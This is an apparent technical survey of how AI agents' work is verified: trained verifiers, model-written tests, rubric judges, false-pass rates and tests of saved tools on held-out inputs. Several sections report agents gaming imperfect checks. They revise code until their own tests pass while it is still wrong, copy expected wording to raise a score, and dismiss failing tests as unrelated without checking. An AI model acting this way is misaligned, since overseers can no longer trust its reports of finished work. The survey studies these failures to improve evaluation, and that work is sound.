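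On 43,445 runs from held-out issues, the verifier's accuracy rose from 57% before training to 66% after imitation and 78% after practice. Always answering yes would have given 66%, because that share of the runs succeeded. The final verifier recognised only 64% of the failed runs. On issues from R2E-Gym, one of the three data sources, it was 62% accurate, while always answering yes would have given 68%. Hu and Chong suggest this may be because there was less R2E-Gym data. They haven't yet tested whether the verifier helps select among attempts or whether its written analyses are sound, so an agent that uses an analysis to revise a skill could be fixing the wrong fault.

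Judges without special training have achieved smaller gains on the same benchmark. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among three attempts, each from a different model. Its choices solved 78.2% of the issues. The best of the three models alone solved 76.8%, and perfect choices would have solved 84.4%. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) reports a cheaper approach, in which a small trained model checks about 3% of an agent's steps as it works. This raised the solve rate from 75.5% to 77.2% and the cost by 9%. Judging three complete attempts with LLM-as-a-Verifier gave a solve rate of 75.9% at 3.5 times the original cost. The differences in solve rate are only slightly larger than the variation between runs.

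### Training the test writer

Tests are easier to inspect than a scorer's verdict because anyone can read and run them. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang et al., 2025) presents CURE, which trains one model to write both programs and unit tests. For each problem, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests, and CURE runs every program on every test. It also runs the programs on trusted tests from the dataset and counts a program as correct if it passes all of them.

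The reward for a program is the number of trusted tests it passes. The reward for a generated test depends on how it treats the correct and wrong programs:

- If every correct program passes, the reward is the number of wrong programs that fail.
- If any correct program fails, the reward is minus the number of wrong programs that pass.

Suppose ten programs are correct and six are wrong. A test that accepts all ten correct programs and rejects four of the wrong ones gets a reward of 4. A test that all 16 programs pass gets 0, because it doesn't separate correct programs from wrong ones. A test that rejects one correct program and accepts five wrong ones gets −5. CURE's printed formula for this reward multiplies over all the programs instead of only the correct ones, which would make a positive reward impossible, so implementations should follow the verbal explanation instead.

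Wang and colleagues derive the reward from the way they use the tests, which is to choose the program that passes the most. Let *p* be the share of generated tests that are right, *a* the chance that a wrong program passes a right test, and *b* the chance that a wrong program passes a wrong test. They assume that correct programs pass every right test and fail every wrong one. A correct program's average lead over a wrong one, per test, is then

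*μ* = *p*(1 − *a*) − (1 − *p*)*b*.

If *μ* is positive, the chance of ranking the correct program higher approaches 1 as the number of tests *m* grows, and is at least about 1 − e^(−*μ*²*m*/8). This lower bound is weak when there are few tests. With *μ* = 0.5 and 16 tests, it is only 39%.

The formula can give a negative *μ* when the programs and tests misread the problem in the same way, as in CodeT's sorting problem. Suppose only 40% of the tests are right, and wrong programs pass 30% of the right tests and 90% of the wrong ones. Then *μ* is 0.28 − 0.54 = −0.26, and adding tests makes a wrong choice more likely. CURE's training raises *p* and lowers *a* and *b*, but that doesn't guarantee a positive *μ* on a new kind of problem.

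Wang and colleagues trained two general models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, on 4,500 programming-contest problems. Averaged over both models and five benchmarks, the share of generated tests that were correct rose by 37.8 percentage points, the success rate of a single program by 5.3 points, and the success rate of a program chosen from 16 candidates by 9.0 points. For the larger model on problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, the share of correct tests rose from 20.7% to 82.3%, single-program success from 7.3% to 12.1%, and success with 16 candidates from 12.5% to 25.9%. Test writing improved much more than programming, which makes sense because working out one correct example is usually easier than solving the whole problem.

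The tests also helped other models. When a 4-billion-parameter model trained with CURE wrote the tests for GPT-4o-mini's programs, the chosen program was right 5.5 points more often than when GPT-4o-mini wrote its own. Wang and colleagues then used the small model's tests in place of trusted ones to train another model and got a similar improvement. As they say, CURE needs no ground-truth code, but its training did need trusted tests for every problem. The benchmarks also consist of short programs with exact outputs. A test writer of this kind could probably check a date parser, but the results provide little evidence that it could check instructions for preparing a report.

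*RM-RF* (2026) describes UTRL as training two models against each other, with one writing tests to catch bugs in the other's code. If the test writer were rewarded only for catching bugs, it could win by writing tests that no correct program passes, so this kind of training also needs a reliable way to tell valid tests from invalid ones.

### Checking reports and spreadsheets

There are rarely enough graded reports and spreadsheets to train a scorer. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han et al., 2026) instead uses an ordinary model as the verifier, giving it tools, access to the task's files and a library of checking skills. The same model does the work and verifies it. As verifier, it sees ten attempts at each task but no reference answer or grading rubric.

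In one of their examples, the task asks for a company's revenue in 2025. Two attempts take 100 million from a draft report, and a third takes 120 million from the final version. All three label the figure as US dollars. One session, the disagreement resolver, looks for evidence to settle the points where the attempts differ. Here it checks the version history and supports 120 million. Another session, the consensus challenger, checks the claims that all the attempts share, and finds in the source file that the currency should be euros. A fresh session then reads both sets of findings, selects the best attempt and corrects it.

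A majority vote would have chosen the wrong amount and kept the wrong currency. To see how common such errors are, Zhang and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.8's answers across ten attempts at each task in APEX-Agents, a benchmark of banking, legal and consulting work. When all ten answers agreed, they were wrong 34% of the time. When they disagreed, at least one was right 74% of the time, but the most common answer was right only 47%.

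These are the average scores over five benchmarks of office and coding work:

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote over ten attempts | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier | 49.5 | 51.2 |
| Judge with access to the files | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness, selection only | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| VeriHarness, selection and correction | 53.4 | 56.1 |
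| Perfect selection | 62.7 | 63.1 |

Access to the files gave about half the gain from selection, and the rest came from the division of work and the skills. The gains are consistent across benchmarks, but selection still falls about ten points short of a perfect choice. On several benchmarks the grader is a model with a rubric, so part of the gain could reflect grader bias. SpreadsheetBench 2 avoids this problem by comparing cells with a reference workbook, and the full system gained 4.9 and 4.2 points there.

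An agent can also write the checking skills. One learned skill is an instruction to read the period in a growth rate's label and confirm that the formula uses the columns for that period. To test whether the skill library could improve, Zhang and colleagues used about 75% of the tasks for development and held out about 25%, keeping tasks with shared documents or templates in the same group. In each round, Claude Opus 4.8 read the failures on development tasks, along with the grader's verdict on each item, and proposed several new libraries. A filter rejected proposals that contained task names or reference answers. The best proposal replaced the current library if it scored at least as well on the development tasks.

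On the held-out tasks, the library that began empty raised scores over having no skills by 11.0 points on APEX-Agents and 5.7 on SpreadsheetBench 2. It also beat the human-written library. Starting from the human-written library worked best, with gains of 6.8 and 3.7 points over the original version. These are single estimates without significance tests, and scores sometimes fell between rounds, so the exact gains are uncertain.

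Zhang and colleagues caution that they haven't shown improvement without grader feedback during development, or on other kinds of tasks. The grader's feedback was also much more detailed than the pass or fail that CoEvoSkills is supposed to give its agents. An agent without a grader could use a finished library, but this experiment doesn't show that it could extend one. A company could supply the feedback by having an accountant mark a few dozen old reports item by item.

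The development feedback seems to have taught the verifier that a recalculation matching all the attempts doesn't confirm the answer, which it had trouble noticing alone. The libraries for both benchmarks came to include a warning about this. In about 70% of the shared errors that the challenger examined but didn't overturn on APEX-Agents, it had checked a correct intermediate result while the mistake was in a later step.

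### Judging how an agent uses a skill

An agent can pass a task without using the skill it was given, or after ignoring half of its instructions. *SkillCoach* (Zhu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) therefore judges the record of the run separately from the result. Its rubrics cover whether the agent chose the right skills, followed the important steps, did them in the right order and checked its work before submitting. The agent gets credit for a step only if the record contains evidence of it, such as a script call, and not just a claim to have done it.

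In SkillCoach, a model drafts each rubric from the task, its curated skills and some sample runs. A judge applies the rubric to more runs, and another model proposes small changes, such as a clearer evidence requirement. A change is accepted only if it improves the rubric on separate validation runs without dropping an essential check. The acceptance criteria include agreement between the process scores and the hidden tests, so developing the rubric also depends on a grader.

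On 50 tasks from families not used in training, the evolved rubrics covered 83.7% of the points in a human-made reference, compared with 71.6% for the first drafts. Decisions about which runs to accept agreed with the reference 96% of the time, up from 82%. Gemini 3.1 Pro made these comparisons, so they depend partly on one model's reading of the rubrics.

Zhu and colleagues then used the rubrics to choose example runs for training two small Qwen3.5 models. The models had to find the right skill among five irrelevant ones:

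| Runs used for training | Tasks passed, 4B model (%) | Tasks passed, 9B model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 14 |
| Passed the hidden tests | 6 | 18 |
| Also scored at least 0.95 on the first rubric | 16 | 28 |
| Also scored at least 0.95 on the evolved rubric | 24 | 32 |

Selecting runs by process as well as result made a substantial difference. The benefit of evolving the rubric, the last step, is less certain, because with it the smaller model passed only four more of the 50 tasks and the larger model only two more.

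These rubrics treat the curated skills as correct. An agent that follows a faulty skill, such as the one with the wrong unit, will score well on process, while an agent that notices the mistake may lose points for departing from the instructions. SkillCoach is therefore better for checking whether agents use a trusted skill properly than for judging whether a new skill can be trusted.

### When to use a judge and when to use a test

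A judge can assess things that are hard to express as an assertion, such as whether a report used the final accounts or left out a requested section. It can also find problems in runs that produce a correct result. When Zhu and colleagues added irrelevant skills, Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate fell only from 72% to 70%, but its score for choosing the right skills fell from 98% to 78%. In a larger library, that weakness could cause it to fail more tasks.

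A judge that only reads a record can easily miss a bug that appears when the code runs. A test that covers the relevant input catches the bug every time, and its result doesn't depend on how convincing the agent's explanation sounds. A judge adds little where a program can check a requirement exactly, such as whether a column adds up. Where the tests are incomplete, using a judge alongside them can help. Shum and colleagues trained one agent with rewards from tests alone and another with rewards from both tests and their scorer. The first solved 51.8% of the issues and the second solved 54.8%.

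Tests are usually much cheaper to repeat than model judgments. VeriHarness's selection step costs $1.44 per task with Gemini 3.5 Flash and $3.92 with Claude Opus 4.8, and corrections cost about three times as much as selection. Generating the ten attempts costs even more, roughly $40, based on the more than $100,000 that Zhang and colleagues spent on about 26,000 attempts. A trained scorer needs less work per task, but Hu and Chong's reinforcement learning alone took about 533 hours on 128 processors.

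A trained scorer may be less accurate on unusual tasks, with no error message to reveal it, whereas a written test remains valid as long as its expected answer is right. Hu and Chong's training and test runs all came from one coding model in one harness, so their 78% doesn't show how well the verifier would judge another agent's work, especially on a different kind of task such as an expense report. Anyone who wants to use a scorer on new material should first grade a sample by hand, including enough failed runs to check whether the scorer can recognise them.

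## Measuring how often a passing check is wrong

A hand-graded sample shows how far to trust any substitute check, whether it is a set of tests, a trained scorer or a judge. The auditor draws a random sample of finished results and records the check's verdict on each. Someone who hasn't seen those verdicts then grades the same results. The sample has to include results the check rejected, or it can't show how many good results the check rejects.

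### The error table

Yan and colleagues compared OpenSkill's self-made tests with the hidden tests on 84 SkillsBench tasks. Their percentages convert to these counts:

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-made tests passed | 33 | 25 | 58 |
| Self-made tests failed | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Total | 41 | 43 | 84 |

*Precision* is the share of passes that are right, here 33/58, or 57%. *Recall* is the share of right results that pass, 33/41, or 80%. The *false-pass rate* is the share of wrong results that pass, 25/43, or 58%. The false-pass rate is easily confused with the share of passes that are wrong, which is 25/58, or 43%.

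A result has a 49% chance of being right before its test outcome is known, 57% if it passes and 31% if it fails. Yan and colleagues conclude that the tests follow the true outcomes closely enough to be used alone to decide when a skill is finished. The link is probably real (*p* = 0.035), but the tests pass more than half of the wrong results, which makes them a poor basis for that decision.

The 57% precision may be too high. Yan and colleagues say a task counts as right only if every run passed every hidden test, but then the average score would have been at least 49%, and it was 43.6%. More likely, a task counted as right if any of its five runs passed, in which case a user who runs the skill once will succeed less often than the table suggests. The sample is also small, with a 95% interval from about 44% to 69%.

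To see how much better the tests would have to be, let *π* be the share of results that are right, *R* the recall and *F* the false-pass rate. Then

precision = *πR*/(*πR* + (1 − *π*)*F*).

For 90% precision at the same recall, *F* would have to fall from 58% to about 9%. To show with 95% confidence that *F* is below 9%, an auditor would need about 34 wrong results, all rejected by the check. If half of all results are wrong, the auditor would have to grade nearly 70 results to find that many.

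The formula also shows why precision doesn't carry over from one kind of task to another. With OpenSkill's recall and false-pass rate, a pass would be right 93% of the time for an agent that gets 90% of its tasks right, but only 26% of the time for an agent that gets 20% right. Precision reported alone may therefore mostly reflect how easy the tasks were.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 write up to six unit tests for a short programming problem and revise its program when the tests failed. It reported false-positive rates of 1.4% on HumanEval and 16.3% on MBPP, another set of short Python problems. These rates are the share of passing programs that were wrong, so the comparable OpenSkill figure is 43%.

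Shinn and colleagues also report that 40% of the programs that failed their tests on HumanEval were right, as were 59% on MBPP. If all these figures describe the final programs, which scored 91% on HumanEval and 77% on MBPP, about 14% of the wrong programs on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP passed the tests. Consistent with this, the loop raised accuracy on HumanEval from 80% with a single GPT-4 attempt to 91%, but lowered it on MBPP from 80% to 77%, even though 84% of the passing programs there were right.

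Agents from 2026 have the same difficulty on larger jobs. In *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), ten agents built software features in successive stages, with no outside feedback. The agent's last test run passed in 73.8% of the 2,630 stages. The new behaviour was right in 52.7% of these passing stages, compared with 50.4% of all stages. These numbers imply that about 70% of the wrong stages ended with a passing self-test.

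Passing tests were least reliable when the previous stage had failed, with only 24.5% of them right. The agents were building on faulty code that their new tests rarely covered. A skill that calls an older tool from the library carries the same risk.

The agents also made little use of failing tests. They dismissed 321 of 367 final failures as unrelated or already present, but they had checked only 23 of those by running the same test on the starting code.

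### Covering a requirement without testing it correctly

Yan and colleagues also report a much more favorable figure for OpenSkill's tests. They sampled 15 tasks and had Claude Opus 4.6 judge whether the purpose of each hidden test, such as checking a number's accuracy, appeared anywhere in the self-made tests. Claude judged that it did for 120 of the 135 hidden tests (88.9%).

Self-made tests can cover 88.9% of the hidden tests' purposes and still have a false-pass rate of 58%, because a result counts as right only if it passes every hidden test, and the sampled tasks had an average of nine each. If the gaps were spread at random, the self-made tests would cover all nine purposes on only about 35% of tasks (0.889⁹). The true share is probably higher because the gaps were concentrated in a few kinds of test.

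The larger problem is that two tests can have the same purpose but different thresholds. In the exoplanet run, both the surrogate and the hidden grader tested the accuracy of the period, but the surrogate accepted an error of 1%. A judge that compares only purposes would count that hidden test as covered.

Yan and colleagues sorted OpenSkill's 25 false passes by how wrong the results were. Twelve were near misses that passed 81% of the hidden tests on average. Eleven were partly right and passed 52%. Two were completely wrong. A near miss can still be harmful, because a failed test may be the one that checks the total.

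Of the eight correct results that the tests rejected, three failed only one or two overly strict assertions. For the other five, the tests never ran properly, mostly because the task, such as repairing a build system, didn't suit the test framework. An auditor should record such cases as "no verdict", since a broken test isn't evidence for or against the result.

Wang and colleagues found a similar gap between coverage and accuracy. When the agents' tests exercised every acceptance criterion, 54.9% of stages in *FeatureArc* were right, compared with 42.1% when the tests exercised only some. Nearly half of the fully covered stages were still wrong. The researchers then examined 60 fully covered stages in which the agents' tests had passed but the hidden tests had failed. The agents had tested for the wrong thing even though they had the information they needed. In 34 stages, the specification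 explicitly stated the first expectation that the code failed to meet, and in the other 26, that expectation followed from the specifications or the existing code.

One way to test the thresholds is to add a small error to a correct result. If someone changes one total in a correct expense report by £10 and every test still passes, the tests are too loose, however many requirements they cover.

Adding tests cannot raise the false-pass rate, but it can lower recall by rejecting correct solutions. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), adding generated tests to a set of programming problems reduced the average share of wrong solutions that passed every test from 8.27% to 2.11%. But on 134 of 257 problems, the new tests also rejected some correct solutions. Both rates therefore need to be measured again after the tests change.

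### Revising until the check passes

A loop gives a wrong result several chances to pass. Suppose an artifact stays wrong through every revision, and in each round it has an independent 58% chance of passing. The chance that it passes within three rounds is

1 − (1 − 0.58)³ ≈ 0.93.

This is an illustration, not an estimate for OpenSkill, because OpenSkill's 58% already reflects up to three repairs. A check that passed only 25% of wrong results in each round would have passed 58% of them after three rounds.

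In practice, rounds of testing and revision aren't independent. If the tests stay the same and a revision doesn't fix the fault, the test that caught it will catch it again, which makes a later false pass less likely. But the agent reads the failed tests and edits the artifact to satisfy them, which makes a pass more likely even if the artifact is no better.

Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, measured how reliable these later passes are. They had models write repairs and tests for 449 software issues, then revise for up to 15 rounds if the tests didn't pass:

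| Model | Wrong among immediate passes | Wrong among passes after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50 of 229 (21.8%) | 14 of 22 (63.6%) |
| GPT-4o | 58 of 176 (33.0%) | 13 of 22 (59.1%) |

In one issue, about how the web framework Django displays stored data, the generated test tried only one valid value. The revised code handled that value but failed on the invalid data in the hidden tests. Hiding the test from Claude and telling it only whether the repair had passed didn't clearly help. In the version that gave Claude the least information, 8 of 14 later passes were wrong.

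Some of the difference between the two columns comes from the difficulty of the issues rather than from revision, because only the issues that failed at first went through the loop. For example, suppose an agent always solves half of its tasks and never solves the other half, and its check accepts every right result and 20% of wrong ones. The share of accepted results that are wrong is 17% after one round and 47% after ten independent rounds, because the check has had ten chances to accept a wrong result for each task the agent can't solve.

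Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that retrying until an imperfect check passes can raise accuracy only up to a limit, no matter how much computing is used. When they counted the harm done by false passes, the best number of attempts was often below ten. An agent should therefore record how many rounds each artifact needed, and an auditor should separately grade those that passed only after many rounds.

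OpenSkill may overfit to its own tests. On SocialMaze, the social-reasoning benchmark, it scored 82.7% with a limit of three rounds, 79.9% with five and 78.0% with ten. The agent with no skill scored 81.6%, higher than OpenSkill at the two longer limits.

Yan and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting, and a decline is consistent with that. But they give no error bars. OpenSkill also keeps its latest version even when an earlier one was better, so careless editing could have made the skills worse. If the score on the self-made tests rose from round to round while the real score fell, overfitting would be the better explanation.

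### Optimising an imperfect score

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic measurement of this effect. It studies reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Because collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive, the researchers used one large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, used these to select answers, and scored the selected answers with the large model.

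As they selected harder, the small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and fell. For a method that generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score, they fitted the true score with

*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *βd*), where *d*² = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

Here *d* measures how far the selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones, and *α* and *β* depend on the small reward model. The true score peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*). Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000. Training the small model on more comparisons raised the true score and reduced the damage. A different formula, *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*), fitted the results of reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself.

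Random error alone doesn't explain the fall. Suppose the small model's score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Then half of any rise in the measured score is real, so harder selection still improves the answers. The true score can fall only if the errors behave differently, for example if they are larger for the unusual answers that a hard search finds.

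Later work found the same pattern elsewhere but also showed that it isn't inevitable. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits training methods that use no separate reward model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a score always too high by the same amount still ranks every result correctly, so selecting by it does no harm. The damage depends on whether the errors favour the kind of change the search makes. In one experiment the paper cites, a model's explanations were scored on how well they matched the expected ones. Revising the prompt raised the score from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model had copied the expected wording and was no more precise at identifying defects.

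Nobody has a formula for how many rounds a skill builder can safely run. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that even for reward models, Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the effect of more preference data. A skill loop also differs from their setting because it usually runs for a few rounds and may rewrite its tests as it goes.

Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, studied a loop of that kind. Seven models wrote programs to play five Atari games, along with tests of those programs, and revised both over ten rounds. Final scores on the models' own tests ranged from 0.70 to 1.00. GPT-5.5's tests gave its programs a perfect score in all five games, yet its Pong program lost 21–0, the worst possible result.

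Guo and colleagues also derive a limit for any check that uses only evidence the agent can see. If *α* is the chance of rejecting a good revision and *β* the chance of accepting a bad one, then

*α* + *β* ≥ 1 − TV,

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference in how often any visible pattern occurs with good and with bad revisions. If the most telling pattern appears with 60% of good revisions and 40% of bad ones, the two error rates must add up to at least 80%. OpenSkill's add up to about 78%. Writing more tests from the same evidence can't get past this limit, but new evidence can, such as a bank statement for an expense report.

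An audit of ordinary results can also miss the errors that affect a loop. *When Better Gets Worse* (Wang, Yuan and Zhao, 2026) shows that a check can rank agents' strategies well overall and still misjudge the changes a loop proposes. In 51 of 90 test cases from games, none of the options the check rated highest was among those that performed best in use. The audit sample should therefore come from the revisions the loop produces.

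*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends comparing the check with expert grades before optimisation and again afterwards. If the average score has risen but the check agrees less with the experts, the first comparison no longer justifies trusting the check.

### Errors in the trusted tests

An audit's results depend on the accuracy of its trusted grades, and two audits of well-known benchmarks suggest that these grades need checking too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the problems.

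In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required a particular implementation. The tests for one problem imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so correct repairs without that function failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description didn't specify. These shares don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that o3 often failed. But the flawed problems alone make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

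OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports two separate reviews of the 731 public tasks. Agents and a researcher classed 27.4% as broken, and engineers classed 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken overall. Tests that let incomplete repairs pass were the main problem in 4.1% of tasks according to the agent review and 9.4% according to the engineers. Most of the other flaws make the tests reject good work.

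Such errors distort the error table. If the hidden tests had wrongly rejected five of OpenSkill's 25 apparent false passes, its precision would be 66% instead of 57%, and its false-pass rate 53% instead of 58%. An auditor can look for these errors by regrading the 33 tasks where the two sets of tests disagree. Some of the other 51 need regrading too, because correcting only the disagreements can make the check look better but never worse.

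## Testing artifacts on new inputs and new tasks

Even error-free grades cover only existing results. Agents save tools and skills for later work, so evaluators also need to test them on held-out inputs.

### Three tests of increasing strength

Suppose an agent has reconciled March's expenses and saved a skill for the job. The weakest test of that skill is a *replay*, in which a new agent gets the skill and the same March files. A pass shows that the skill contains enough to reproduce March's result. But a script that just prints March's total would also pass, without reading any receipts. CoEvoSkills' high scores on SkillsBench come from replays.

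Stored solutions are usually harder to spot than a hard-coded total. A script might read the receipts but always use March's exchange rate, or the instructions might name the one supplier whose invoices needed correcting.

A *new-input test* asks for the same capability with different data, such as April's receipts or a month that includes a refund. An artifact that just prints a fixed total fails this test. Passing on a random sample of inputs is evidence that an artifact works on similar inputs, but 11 passes out of 11 show with 95% confidence only that it works on at least 76% of them.

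A *new-task test* gives the agent a different job where the skill's procedure should help, such as checking a supplier's invoices against its contract. The agent has to notice that the skill applies, adapt it and combine it with other steps. If agents do better with the skill than without it, the skill contains something they can reuse. A failure is harder to interpret, because the skill may be sound but the agent may never have opened it.

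Researchers have often skipped testing tools on new inputs. Xia and colleagues report that the test sets for CREATOR, CRAFT and *Large Language Models as Tool Makers* had no held-out unit tests.

### Saved tools on inputs the agent never saw

*EvolveTool-Bench* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026) tests tools that agents saved while working. Each session has 11 tasks, and the agent keeps its tool library only for that session. Most sessions use file formats invented for the benchmark, so a model can't have learned them in training.

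| Role | Tasks per session | What the task tests |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 3 | Using the tools supplied at the start |
| Gap | 2 | Writing a tool for a missing capability |
| Variant | 2 | Reusing a tool instead of rewriting it |
| Compose | 1 | Combining tools |
| Regress | 1 | Whether earlier behaviour still works |
| Adversarial | 2 | Edge cases |

In one session, a gap task requires a decoder for an invented binary format, and the agent can reuse the decoder in four later tasks.

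Claude Haiku 4.5 worked through the sessions three times under each of five protocols. With No-Evolution, it had only the seed tools. With One-Shot, it wrote tools without testing them. With the EvoSkill-style protocol, it wrote strategies instead of code. With the ToolMaker-style protocol, it ran its code in a sandbox, diagnosed faults and rewrote the code. With the CREATOR-style protocol, it decided whether it needed a tool before writing and revising one. The original ToolMaker and CREATOR could rely on reference tests or existing code that these tasks don't supply, so the results don't show how well those systems perform.

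The main analysis covers eight of the nine sessions and counts only tasks whose results a program can verify, which leaves 51 decisions per pass, or 153 per protocol over three passes. No protocol measurably raised the share of tasks completed. With this sample size, a gain would have to be about ten percentage points to stand out from chance, so tool creation may have had a smaller effect that went undetected.

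In an earlier version of the paper, Haiku's completion rates were 65% to 67% over all 99 tasks. In the current version, the tool-creating protocols complete about a third of the verified tasks. The set-ups differ in other ways, but Kaliyev and Maryanskyy warn that giving credit for long or plausible answers on unverified tasks can inflate scores.

They then repeated the runs for the three protocols that create tools, saved each tool's source code and ran it on 10 to 22 held-out inputs:

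| Protocol | Tools saved | Average held-out correctness | Tools that scored zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-Shot | 119 | 0.000 | 119 |
| ToolMaker-style | 19 | 0.000 | 19 |
| CREATOR-style | 84 | 0.049 | 77 |
| Total | 222 | 0.018 | 215 (96.8%) |

A correct tool can pass the tests, since hand-written reference tools score 1.00 on all 16 test suites. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy explain that a faulty tool can go unnoticed because the session's verifier checks only the task's result. The date parser's fault, for example, went unnoticed because it handled every American invoice correctly.

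### Wrong logic or a mismatched interface

A tool can score zero because its results are wrong or because they are right but in a format the tests don't accept. If a tool returns a field called "amount" instead of "value", an agent will usually understand it, but an exact test will reject it. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy attribute the zeros to tools that fit only the inputs of their original task. They don't report how many zeros came from wrong logic and how many from mismatched interfaces, so mismatched interfaces may account for some of them.

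Some details suggest that the tests didn't always match the tools. Faulty code often gets an easy input right, yet 215 tools failed on every input, with at least ten inputs each. The tests also check the capability the task called for, and the agent may have written some tools for other purposes. In a gallery of tools written by a Claude Sonnet model, functions named `compute_crc32` and `hmac_sha256` score zero. The names refer to a standard checksum and a standard way of signing messages, and an agent might well write both as helpers for a larger job. If the tests check for the larger job's output, a correct helper will fail them all. The paper prints only fragments of the code, so it isn't clear whether these two functions were correct.

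Wrong logic is still a plausible explanation for many of the others. A decoder that starts reading one byte too late will get every record wrong, so it can score zero even if its interface matches the one the tests expect. CREATOR-style agents also wrote a record validator that scored 1.00 in all three runs, which shows that the tests can accept an interface an agent designed. The reference tools are weak evidence here because their author could presumably see what interface the tests expected.

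The 96.8% is therefore the share of tools that failed to meet the benchmark's specification. The share with faulty logic is probably lower. An evaluator could separate the two causes by running the same tests on each tool's original input, for which the agent is known to have used the tool to get the right answer. A failure there would suggest a mismatch with what the tests expect rather than faulty logic. The evaluator could also have a fresh agent call the tool on new inputs and grade the agent's answer, so that harmless differences in format don't matter.

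### What the stronger model did

The pilot with Claude Sonnet used nine sessions and four runs. In one session, the agent wrote a decoder and completed 95% of its work, but the decoder failed every held-out test. It had passed only half of the agent's own tests, and one of its two later uses was incorrect. Other Sonnet tools did better, though the gallery examples labelled correct score only 0.50. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy don't report the share of zeros for Sonnet, so the pilot doesn't show how much a stronger model would reduce that share.

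The paper reports a "library health" score, which combines measures such as correct reuse, duplication and the share of tools that meet a quality threshold. Two ways of creating tools raised the score by 12.0 and 15.2 points compared with having no new tools. A higher score doesn't necessarily mean that an agent completes more tasks. In the earlier version of the paper, the Sonnet agent with the healthiest library completed 63.6% of its tasks, while the agent without new tools completed 66.7%.

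The results for held-out inputs come mainly from one small model, and the 222 tools aren't independent evidence because agents wrote them repeatedly for the same 16 capabilities. The safer conclusion is that we can infer very little about an agent's tools from the fact that it finished a session. The results aren't enough to conclude that nearly all agent-made tools fail on new inputs.

### Replays compared with new tasks

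*SkillEvolBench* tests the same skills both by replay and on new tasks. It has 180 tasks in 30 families, each family built around one procedure. The agent first works on three learning tasks from a family. After these, a separate model call may write or revise a skill, using a summary of the run and the verifier's feedback. The benchmark then freezes the skill library and gives the agent three new tasks from the same family.

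In a family of debugging tasks, the agent learns by tracing intermittent errors in an analytics service. In one of the new tasks, it has to finish a webhook feature and realise that it must fix a bug first. In another, it could pass a shallow check on a tax calculation by patching individual states without fixing the underlying fault. The last task, which involves a blank profile page, requires two other skills as well as debugging.

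Ten models took part, in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. These are the averages over all ten:

| Condition | Learning tasks (%) | New tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | 40.1, first attempt | 34.7 |
| Self-written skills, revised after failures | 44.1, on replay | 32.1 |
| Summaries of earlier runs, no skills | 48.2, on replay | 37.6 |

Self-written skills raised the score on replayed tasks by four points but lowered it on new tasks by 2.6. Claude Opus 4.6 gained ten points on replayed tasks and lost 5.6 on new ones. A developer who relied on the replay results would have deployed a library that made the agent worse on new tasks. Eight models scored lower on the new tasks, and only Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher, by one task out of 90.

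Agents did slightly better when they updated their skills after every learning task, including those they had passed. With these updates, five of the ten models improved on new tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 gained the most (3.4 points), but the average gain was 0.4 points. GPT-5.4 gained 6.7 points when it began with a human-written skill and kept revising it. The percentages are consistent with a single run per task, so differences of a point or two for one model are weak evidence of a real change.

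The summaries of earlier runs did best on average. *SkillEvolBench* interprets this as a sign that agents lose useful detail when they turn a run into a skill. That may be right, but part of the advantage may also come from easier selection. The benchmark retrieves only summaries from the right family, whereas an agent with a skill library can see skills from several families and must choose among them.

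### Learning from a long sequence of tasks

An agent that keeps working in one session remembers what happened earlier, so the effect of its skills is hard to isolate. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a control that keeps the history but removes the skills. The benchmark has 100 tasks in each of five domains: healthcare, law, mathematics, finance and office work. The tasks get harder and often require abilities from earlier ones. After each task, the agent gets the evaluator's feedback and can create or change skills.

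The baseline agents started every task from scratch. On tasks where both groups produced a valid output, the agents that worked through the sequence scored higher in 14 of 15 combinations of model and domain. They scored lower only with Claude Opus 4.7 in mathematics. The average gain was 0.078 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.3-Codex gained most (0.098), followed by GPT-4o (0.077) and Opus 4.7 (0.058).

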